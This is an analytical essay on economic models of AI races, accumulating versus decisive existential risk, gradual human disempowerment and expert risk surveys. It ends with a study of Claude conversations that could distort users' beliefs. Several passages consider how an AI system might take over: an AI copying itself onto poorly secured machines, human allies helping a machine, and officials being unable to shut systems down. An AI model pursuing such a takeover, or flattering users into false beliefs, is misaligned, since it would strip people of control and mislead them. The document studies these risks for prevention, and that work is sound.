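The physicists who built the first atomic bombs worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, the economist Mattias Polborn (2025) uses their dilemma to introduce a model of AI development. A given explosive power either would or wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, so the physicists' probabilities reflected their own ignorance. Once the first test had left the atmosphere intact, a second country could test an identical bomb without adding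 any risk of ignition, though a much larger bomb might still have been dangerous.

AI could be similar. In an illustration with made-up numbers, capability runs from 0 to 100, and a catastrophe happens as soon as any system reaches some danger level. Nobody knows that level, but it is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100.

A leader that moves from 60 to 65 covers 5 of the 50 points where the danger might begin, so its step adds 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe as judged at the outset. But when the leader takes the step, everyone knows that levels up to 60 are safe. Only 40 points remain, so the chance that the step is fatal is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. Steps of the same size become more dangerous as the leader goes on, and if it reached 95 safely, moving to 100 would be certain to kill everyone.

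Meanwhile, a follower moves from 40 to 55. This step is three times as large as the leader's, but it adds no risk directly, because the leader has already passed 55 without a disaster. Without a leader, the same step would have added 10 percentage points of risk. Risk in this model depends on the most capable system, not on the sum of all systems' capabilities, so ten systems at 55 are no more dangerous than one.

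In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also treat disaster as the crossing of an unknown threshold, and only the leader's technology determines whether anyone crosses it. In their model, a firm creates new danger by developing the technology, not by using what it has already built, so the danger stops if both firms stop developing it.

That may understate the risk from a leader that has gone too far. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a second model, which compares the most capable system with a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research advances. Risk depends on how far the system is above the threshold, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. In this model, a leader that moved to 65 and stopped might go on endangering everyone for years, but a follower's system would still add no risk directly.

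The frontier model is most plausible if the danger comes from capability itself. If the danger also depends on how carefully developers train and guard their systems, a leader reaching 55 safely is weaker evidence that a careless follower will too. The follower might use the wrong training method or give its system access that the leader withheld.

A follower might also decide not to take the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that a lagging state won't use the technology unless it catches up, provided the competitors are only moderately adversarial or the lagging state isn't very capable. That is some reason to concentrate on the leader, but the finding doesn't cover bitter enemies that are nearly level.

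### How a follower can speed up the leader

A follower that adds no risk directly can still make the leader less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed how in *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance is 30%.

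A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how safe the leader can be. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will accept losing as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can raise s no higher than Δ/e without being overtaken.

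With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the runner-up improves until the gap is only 0.3, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The runner-up has raised the risk by 50 percentage points without building the dangerous system. Halving the enmity would lower the risk at that gap to 40%, because the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.6.

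Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. When two bitter enemies compete and capabilities range from 0 to 2, there is no risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The probability of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues also find an exception to the rule that extra teams increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than corner-cutting, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, going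 from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

These percentages are not forecasts. They depend on assumptions such as that giving up one unit of safety is worth exactly as much as gaining one unit of capability. But the runner-up's effect on the leader requires only that caution takes time and that the leader minds being overtaken.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the effect of competition in a more detailed model. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys them all. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose how much goes to capability research.

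He also sets up the main version of the model so that adding labs does not directly change the risk. If all labs devote the same share to capability research, the total danger is the same with two labs or five. Adding labs can therefore change the risk only through how the labs react to one another.

| Racing labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
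|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

The third developer adds 22 points here, entirely by making the race faster. In the earlier calculation, where developers didn't react to one another, the third developer added 2.88 points. A developer that calculates its marginal risk while holding its rivals' behaviour fixed could therefore miss most of that risk.

Gan took the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The table therefore illustrates a mechanism and isn't an independent estimate of its size. When he starts from 25% instead, racing still leads to more risk than a common limit on research would, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

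Polborn disagrees about the effect of extra competitors. In his model, everyone chooses how tightly to restrict their technology, and only the least restricted system determines the risk. Anyone more careful than the most reckless competitor can therefore loosen their restrictions and become more competitive without adding risk. In equilibrium, all of them are equally reckless. The follower's step from 40 to 55 in the frontier model was harmless for the same reason, but once the follower has drawn level with the leader, the next step by either of them is dangerous.

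But with more players, a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. In Polborn's formula, the temptation to be reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 with two players, 2/9 with three and 9/100 with ten. Two players are therefore the worst case, as long as the prize is small enough compared with the catastrophe.

A year later Polborn, with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In their model, firms divide limited resources between safety and the speed that might make them first to build artificial general intelligence. When there are more firms, they put more resources into speed and less into safety, which raises the risk of doom. The later model seems closer to a decisive takeover, in which arriving first matters more than having the best of several products.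 Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that every extra competitor makes the leader more reckless.

A follower's intentions may matter as much as its progress. In one example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, and a slightly weaker follower develops as fast as it can until it catches up. If the follower will then slow down, the leader is willing to let it catch up, and both then advance no faster than safety research. If the follower will never slow down, a leader that waits gets a short safe period but loses its lead. The leader therefore races, because racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to it and waiting is worth 0.3396.

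Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger can encourage caution. If the hazard is high enough, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a leader with a reckless rival does better by pausing briefly. This result requires the firms to agree about how dangerous the technology is. A leader that underestimates the hazard may keep racing where a better-informed one would stop.

### Could a careful developer lower the total?

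The AI developer Anthropic argues that a responsible company can make things worse by stopping. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. It changed this approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

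Adding a more careful developer could lower the chance of doom. In the three-developer example, two developers who each fail at alignment 90% of the time produce an 86.4% chance of doom. If a third is equally likely to reach the deadly level, and to get there first, but fails only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 69.4%, because the careful developer sometimes wins a race that a careless one would have won. The third developer would lower the chance as long as it failed less than about 81% of the time.

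The argument depends on the first superintelligence being able to stop later ones. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, states the same assumption, and its author discusses in a comment what would change if a losing side's misaligned AI could still cause doom. The change is large in the three-developer example. If any one misaligned superintelligence were enough, two careless developers would produce a 92.2% chance of doom, and adding the careful one would raise it to 94.0%, because the careful developer could also fail and its success would no longer protect anyone from its rivals' AIs.

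A careful developer also has to consider how its rivals respond. Suppose that two developers fail 20% of the time and a newcomer fails 10% of the time, with the other assumptions as they were at first. The newcomer reduces the risk from 19.2% to 16.5%. But if the extra competition leads the other two to cut corners and fail 25% of the time, the risk rises to 19.8%, slightly higher than it was without the newcomer. The newcomer's care may also slow it down, so that it less often prevents a careless developer from coming first.

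In Gan's model of a race between three labs, if one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. His formula gives about 61% if the rivals don't react, so most of the reduction comes from removing the restrained lab's own danger. A rule that held all three labs to the same low level would reduce the probability to 6%.

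That is evidence against the claim that restraint by one company is pointless, but only weak evidence against Anthropic. All the labs in Gan's model are equally careful, so when one drops out, the race doesn't lose its safest competitor. He also finds that if the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving lab keeps, a modest slowdown by one lab could make the others speed up.

A company might do more good by staying in the race and letting its rivals see that it is moving slowly. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, summarizes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors in which a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. The company's commitment has to be believable, though, because rivals who expect it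 to speed up whenever they come close have little reason to slow down.

A developer's forecast about its rivals may also depend on its own choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers two sides that can each build superintelligence or hold back. Each side prefers to hold back when the other does if the probability of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10%. Above it, each side would build only because it expected the other to. Both could then correctly predict that their rival will build, but wrongly assume that it would do so whatever they chose.

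## If harms accumulate, is one developer's step graded?

If the danger consists of many small harms, each developer seems to add a small part of it, so one developer's step seems graded. This is right about most of the harms themselves. A voice-cloning tool that helps criminals defraud a thousand more people makes the world somewhat worse, whatever happens later. Li and colleagues point out that harms can build up through repeated use and feedback without any one event clearly breaking a rule, so a regulator could check every release and still miss them.

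It is less obvious that each step makes an existential catastrophe somewhat worse or more likely. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes a process that ends in a collapse, which either happens or doesn't. In gradual disempowerment, people can lose a little influence or a lot, but the loss is existential only if they can never reverse it.

### How much can resilience absorb?

Suppose AI gradually wears down society's resilience, and we can measure the total erosion on a scale from 0 to 100. If society collapses at an unknown threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, each unit of erosion adds one percentage point to the probability of collapse.

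If everyone knows that society can withstand 80 units of harm, its resilience is a buffer, like the banks' cash reserves. The first 80 units add nothing to the risk, and each later unit adds five percentage points.

If the damage lasts, a developer's contribution to the risk depends on the total erosion that society eventually reaches, so a low total today doesn't make its product harmless. Suppose a developer adds five units while total erosion is only 20, and other developers later take the total to 90, where the probability of collapse is 50%. Without those five units, the total would be 85 and the probability 25%. The five units therefore added 25 percentage points, as many as if they had come last. The first 80 units add no risk only if erosion stops there.

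A developer relying on the buffer therefore needs to know today's total and forecast everyone's future contributions. If erosion is equally likely to end at 70 or at 90, the developer's five units add 12.5 points on average.

Early contributions matter less if society recovers over time. If half of any erosion disappears every ten years, five units from twenty years ago have shrunk to 1.25. If the total is 90, they now account for 6.25 points of risk instead of 25. Society probably recovers from different harms at very different rates. A company can fix a software bug in days, but people who have stopped trusting the courts may take decades to trust them again.

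A harmful product could even reduce the total erosion of society's resilience. Jedlička expects social reactions to make the path of AI development branch, reverse or change abruptly. If a scandal over one chatbot led to a law that repaired more damage than the chatbot had done, society would end up more resilient. The developer could hardly use this possibility to excuse the product in advance, because the benefit would depend on the product causing a scandal.

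Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers could set and regularly update critical thresholds for AI's social harms by combining risk assessments, historical trends and expert opinion. That seems a sensible way to decide when governments should act. But a warning level agreed by experts is not the level at which society would collapse, so a developer whose product takes total harm just past the warning level hasn't necessarily added more risk than the developer before it.

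### Triggers and recovery

The collapse also needs a triggering event, which makes the buffer less dependable. A society that could easily survive a bank failure might not survive a blackout across three continents, so no single level of erosion is safe against every shock. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), which models a planet with limited reserves and isn't about AI, gives a similar warning about the thresholds in its model. Real thresholds may be uncertain, delayed and dependent on earlier events, and a war or an asteroid could shift them suddenly.

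Suppose today's society has a 0.1% chance each year of suffering a shock it can't survive, and that this chance doubles with every ten units of erosion. The yearly risk is 0.2% after ten units, 3.2% after 50 and 6.4% after 60. Every unit adds some risk, but the ten units after the fiftieth add 32 times as much as the first ten.

AI developers can also make triggers more likely. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that the risk of irreversible harm rises with the number of actions AI systems take. If each important action had an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting an unrecoverable disaster, 100,000 actions would produce a risk of 9.5%. A developer whose systems took another 10,000 would raise the risk by almost a percentage point, to 10.4%, even though each of those actions would be very unlikely to start a disaster.

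One developer may contribute to both the trigger and the weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe cyberattack, and a 20% chance that society would collapse if one happened, so the overall risk is 2%. A new product raises the first figure to 12% by helping hackers, and the second to 25% by spreading distrust. The overall risk rises to 3%, an increase of 1 percentage point. Helping hackers alone would have added 0.4 points, and spreading distrust alone 0.5, so a developer that assessed the two effects separately and added them would underestimate the increase at 0.9 points.

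A developer that says society would collapse anyway hasn't shown that its product makes no difference, because the product could still affect how bad the collapse is. Vredenburgh observes that the potential harm becomes more severe as organisations use more AI systems in connected areas, though it looks significant only when one considers all of them together. A more severe collapse would presumably be harder to recover from. Suppose the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 20%, and one developer reduces the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome afterwards from 97% to 96%. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the existential risk rises from 0.6% to 0.8%, although the catastrophe is no more likely. If the catastrophe were certain, the same change would raise the risk from 3% to 4%.

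However, a lower chance of recovery doesn't always mean a higher existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a safety measure might mostly prevent the milder catastrophes, leaving those that are harder to recover from. If such a measure cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, while the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after a catastrophe fell from 97% to 95%, the existential risk would still fall from 0.6% to 0.5%.

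### Whose damage is it when harms compound?

In the buffer example, every unit of erosion did the same damage, whichever developer caused it. Kasirzadeh instead expects harms to compound, because each one leaves society less able to deal with the next.

Suppose ten identical developers do damage that grows with the square of the number taking part. One developer alone does 1 unit of damage, two do 4, and all ten do 100. Nine would do 81, so if any one of the ten withdrew and the others stayed, the damage would fall by 19, although the average damage per developer is only 10. Adding up this figure for all ten developers gives 190, nearly twice the total damage.

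The sum is too large because it counts interactions twice. The 10 developers each do 1 part of damage on their own, which makes 10 parts. The other 90 come from the 45 pairs of developers. Each pair adds 2 parts because the two products make each other's effects worse. For example, a hacking tool does more damage if another company's chatbot has taught people to distrust official warnings. If either company withdrew, all of that extra damage would disappear, so the sum includes it once for each company.

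The blog post *Shapley values* (2019) discusses the same problem with charitable donations. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project, and together they do 15 units of good. If either had kept their money, all 15 would have been lost, so each can claim all 15, and their claims add up to 30. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each person adds over every order in which people could have joined. It gives Alice and Bob 7.5 each, and would give each of the ten developers 10.

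The method is also useful when developers differ in size. If a large developer has only five competitors, all equally small, and contributes as much as the five combined, it would remove 75 of the 100 parts of damage by withdrawing alone. Each small developer would remove 19 by doing the same, so the figures for all six add up to 170. Their Shapley values are 50 for the large developer and 10 for each small one, in proportion to their contributions. The shares are proportional because damage here grows with the exact square of the total contribution, and with most other curves they wouldn't be.

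There is no single obvious way to measure a developer's share of the damage. If one developer withdrew and the other nine carried on, the damage would fall by 19. If the developers had to pay compensation, 10 each would be a reasonable split. But a developer that gives its average share of 10 as the effect of its own decision leaves out almost half of that effect. Overdetermination creates the opposite problem, because when three developers could each build a deadly superintelligence, their marginal risks add up to far less than the total risk.

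Compounding can also use up a buffer very quickly. Suppose the damage is erosion and society can withstand 80 units, as before. Eight developers do 64 units of damage and pose no risk of collapse. Nine do 81, so the risk is 5%. Ten do 100, and collapse is certain. Any one of the ten could reduce the risk by 95 percentage points by withdrawing, so each developer's decision is very close to all-or-nothing even though the harms accumulated gradually.

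Damage can't compound forever, because society has only so much to lose. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that two factors that reinforce each other at one stage of their S-shaped curve may not do so near the top, where it flattens. If damage grew with the square root of the number of developers, the first of ten would do about 32% of the total damage and the tenth only about 5%. Nobody knows where society is on such a curve, so it isn't safe to assume that the next developer will do either more or less damage than the last.

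### Is there a point of no return?

Gradual disempowerment seems to be the best example of a catastrophe that comes in degrees. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. If governments handed more and more decisions to AI, human agency might fall from 0.8 to 0.7 and then to 0.6. The scale only illustrates the idea, and they treat permanence as a separate question, so a society might fall to 0.3 and later recover, or fall only to 0.6 and never rise again.

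Kulveit and colleagues also treat the loss of influence as existential because it would be "effectively irreversible". They say researchers still have to find out whether thresholds or tipping points exist.

Even if the loss became permanent, it would still matter how much influence people had left. Being stuck at 0.6 would be much better than being stuck at 0.1, and a developer that lowered the final level from 0.6 to 0.59 would make the outcome slightly worse. Whether 0.6 counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what we mean by a "drastic" loss. But one more AI system could affect whether people can still recover, however we define that term.

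*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) compares this to a city that gradually falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, which makes them harder to stop from doing more of the same. Early on, the city can still get the problem under control, but at some point it no longer can. That point usually comes well before the criminals have taken over completely, and people typically can't tell when it comes. A commenter on the post adds that an organisation may find out whether it can still act only by trying, and by then it may be too late.

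Some researchers have used mathematical models to explain why such a point might exist. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people who delegate more work to AI as its ability surpasses theirs. These people lose skills they don't practise, and they need some skill to learn more. AI capability and human skill both range from 0 to 1. When AI capability is below 0.8, average human skill settles above 0.8. It settles at 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85, at 0.16 when it is 0.9, and at less than 0.05 when it is 0.95.

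Average skill declines steeply but not all at once, although Park and colleagues call this an abrupt collapse. The decline is spread out because chance events in their simulation make some people dependent before others. At the steepest point, an increase of 0.01 in AI capability lowers average skill by about 0.12. At a capability of 0.95, hardly any skill is left to lose. A developer's step along this curve has a graded effect on the outcome, but it could do a great deal of damage or almost none, depending on when the developer takes it.

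On the benchmarks Park and colleagues use, GPT-4 already scored 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in 2025. These scores are hard to take literally, since an AI system can do very well on a bar exam without being able to do most of a lawyer's job. Taken literally, they would mean that the most damaging steps are behind us, although people's skills might take years to fall to their new level. In their model, periodic AI failures also leave people with 2.7 times as much skill, because they have to practise, so a less reliable product might do less of this kind of harm.

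While AI is available, the model has a tipping point that separates people who keep their skills from those who drift into complete dependence. If people stopped using AI altogether, their skills would always return, but the speed would depend on how much skill they had left. In the learning equation, a person with half of full skill improves about 25 times as fast as a person with none. Recovery from near zero could take so long that the loss would be permanent for practical purposes, though no exact number of years separates "very slow" from "permanent".

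Sahoo proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions. Once their capacity to question AI decisions falls below it, rebuilding that capacity would cost more than they could justify spending. The threshold depends partly on how fast AI improves and how much institutions have delegated. One developer could therefore bring an institution closer to the threshold by reducing its capacity, by raising the threshold, or both. Suppose an institution's capacity is 50 and the threshold is 30. If a new model leads the institution to delegate more, lowering its capacity by 4, and the model's abilities raise the threshold by 3, the margin shrinks from 20 to 13.

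In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach the threshold after about 18 years, or about 25 with standard safeguards such as formal procedures for contesting AI decisions. But the basic equation for capacity has no term for rebuilding it, so capacity can never rise. The model therefore assumes much of the irreversibility it is supposed to explain, and is weak evidence that a real institution could not recover.

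A developer doesn't have to know whether the point of no return is sharp. If it is sharp but hidden, and equally likely to come at any of the next hundred releases, each release adds one percentage point to the probability of permanent loss. If there is no sharp point, each release might instead lower the chance that people ever regain their influence from, say, 60% to 59%, which adds the same risk. The vagueness of "permanent" would excuse the developer only if its release left people's real prospects of recovery unchanged.

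There could also be several points of no return. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suggest that different degrees of permanent disempowerment may each have their own. For instance, people might lose the power to overturn AI decisions in court long before they lost the power to choose a government. If people lost their influence in ten equal, permanent stages, a graph of the outcome would look like a staircase. With a thousand stages, the graph would look almost like a smooth slope, and most steps by a large developer would make the permanent outcome somewhat worse.

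### Erosion that makes a takeover easier

Kasirzadeh separates the accumulative route from the decisive one, but accumulating harms could also make a decisive catastrophe more likely. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt give the example of HIV, which kills people by damaging their immune systems until otherwise minor infections become fatal. They expect most existential catastrophes to involve something similar. They think an AI takeover would, except in the most extreme scenarios, probably include a period in which people gradually lost the ability to recognise the threat, coordinate a response or carry it out.

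In the frontier model, where the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, a developer behind the leader adds no risk directly. But the danger level presumably depends on how well people can defend themselves. If society's defences weaken enough to lower the danger level by five, its range shifts to 45 to 95. For a leader at 60, the probability of catastrophe, as judged at the outset, then rises from 20% to 30%. It would also rise to 30% if defences stayed the same and the leader advanced to 65, and to 40% if both changes happened.

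A developer far behind the frontier could therefore add as much risk as the leader does, by selling products that make people easier to deceive or computer networks easier to break into. Even if the leader had reached a capability of 60 without a disaster, a five-unit fall in society's defences would carry the same 12.5% chance of catastrophe as the leader's next five-unit step. The leader's record would no longer be evidence that 60 was safe, because society would face the same system with weaker defences.

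Dependence on AI could weaken those defences without any criminal or hostile use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers emergencies in which officials might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. Officials are more likely to act if society could cope with the shutdown. A company that sells scheduling software to hospitals could make this harder even if it is nowhere near building a superintelligence. If hospitals could no longer admit patients without its software, officials might wait too long to order a shutdown that disabled it.

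A commenter on the disempowerment post compares an AI takeover to the European conquest of the Americas, in which the decisive events were fairly quick and the conquerors had many native allies. Hernán Cortés's better weapons helped him conquer the Aztecs quickly, but so did neighbouring peoples who already hated them. A society that AI had divided over many years might similarly contain people willing to help a machine against their rivals.

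All of this assumes that human defences would make a difference. Another commenter worries more about a threat that destroys those defences in a single strike, and a sufficiently powerful superintelligence might defeat a united society as easily as a divided one. The frontier model can represent this with a different exchange rate. If it took 100 units of social erosion to lower the danger level by one unit, five units of erosion would add only 0.1 percentage points of risk instead of 10. The rate would also vary from harm to harm. Poor computer security could greatly help an AI system that needed to copy itself onto other machines, while unemployment might help it much less.

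Developers can also strengthen defences, for instance by using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. In the original version of the model, a trailing developer that weakened society's defences by five units but also strengthened them by seven would reduce the probability of catastrophe by four percentage points.

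## What does the evidence say about which account fits AI?

No AI system has taken over the world, and no society has collapsed under many smaller AI harms, so the evidence about which account fits AI is indirect. Researchers have asked experts what they expect, searched people's conversations with AI for small harms, and measured how quickly AI systems improve.

### What experts think of the two routes

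Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, so every expert's figure is a best guess. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. It also reports that attendees surveyed before a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question.

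In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in existential risk work estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who choose this work have usually already decided that the danger is serious. One critic guessed that the invited group represented only about 30% of current thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

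These totals don't help much in choosing between the accounts, because each one counts both sudden extinction and a slow, permanent loss of influence. One person at the summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought extinction would most likely follow from the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The second comment sounds like the accumulative account, but we can't infer from a few comments how everyone else divided their estimates.

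A 2021 survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three of the scenarios were the takeover that people associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the slow catastrophe and the sudden breakdown from Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

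The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. As a group, the researchers thought Christiano's slow catastrophe about as likely as Bostrom's takeover, but individually they disagreed a great deal. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

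I would be wary of reading much into the even split.

People who are unsure tend to spread their probability evenly over the options they are given, so listing two slow scenarios and one takeover scenario might have made the slow route look twice as likely as a takeover. The scenarios can also overlap. If lesser harms weakened society until an AI system could seize power, a respondent could reasonably have chosen either route. The survey also counted any catastrophe that better decisions about AI would have avoided. As one reader pointed out, this technically includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system could have prevented.

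Opinion may have moved away from Bostrom's scenario. In the 2021 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field, though some may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while respondents on average slightly favoured fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Those answers are about where extra effort would help, so a person could think a misaligned takeover is the most likely catastrophe and still believe that enough people are working on it.

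### Forecasts of particular harms

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions made in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. An attack on infrastructure also triggers the collapse in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, but an event that killed 50 people would be a very small trigger.

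The experts gave much lower odds to a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by then.

Forecasters usually explained this fivefold difference by saying that faster progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. That would also make accumulating harms more dangerous, so the difference is not clear support for the decisive account, even though the danger rises with capability. The definition fits neither account well, because it leaves out a takeover that keeps people alive and a loss of influence that takes fifty years, and it includes disasters that more than seven billion people might survive.

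The institute also asked experts how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit now classifies two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two more will join them and a 5% chance that at least three more will. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same.

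That is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but it is still a prediction, and democracies that decline can recover. A lasting fall in the share of income that goes to workers would be better evidence, since most people get their economic influence from wages. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as trade or weaker unions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no extra measures against them. Their estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities,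 18% for the centralisation of power and 12.8% for false information.

These percentages are far higher than those from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert gave a global AI catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030 even with rapid progress. The difference probably comes mostly from the definition of "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output), or comparable damage to something like democracy.

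The estimate for dangerous capabilities, the risk closest to the decisive account, was slightly higher than the estimate for the centralisation of power, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The dangerous capabilities category covers harm from criminals using a capable system as well as harm from a system with bad goals. With practical and cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about ten percentage points, to 12%, and the estimate for the centralisation of power fell by about seven points, to 11%. One expert thought centralised power would be especially hard to spread out again because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

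If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, there would be an 85% chance that at least one did. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reasoning because the risks are probably correlated and the survey didn't cover them jointly. Joint estimates are the most important missing information for the accumulative account, because Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that many harms make one another worse, and 24 separate estimates can't show whether they would.

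In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs.

Most of these worries appear in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, but someone who worries about fake news needn't believe it could help to end civilisation. The 3% figure also doesn't show that researchers think existential risk is negligible. A person could give it a 5% chance, as the median researcher did in 2023, and still worry more about a harm that is happening now. The response rate was only 7.6%, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024.

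### Small harms in conversations with Claude

If harms from AI are accumulating, researchers should be able to find some of them now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on Kulveit's paper about gradual disempowerment.

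Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation, so they mainly measured the conversation's potential to have one of these effects. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment rarely arises, such as most requests for help with code. A more capable Claude model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a fairly weak test on a four-level scale.

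According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example if Claude confirmed their belief in a government plot. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, such as when a user relies on Claude for moral verdicts, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as when a user lets Claude make decisions in many parts of life. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

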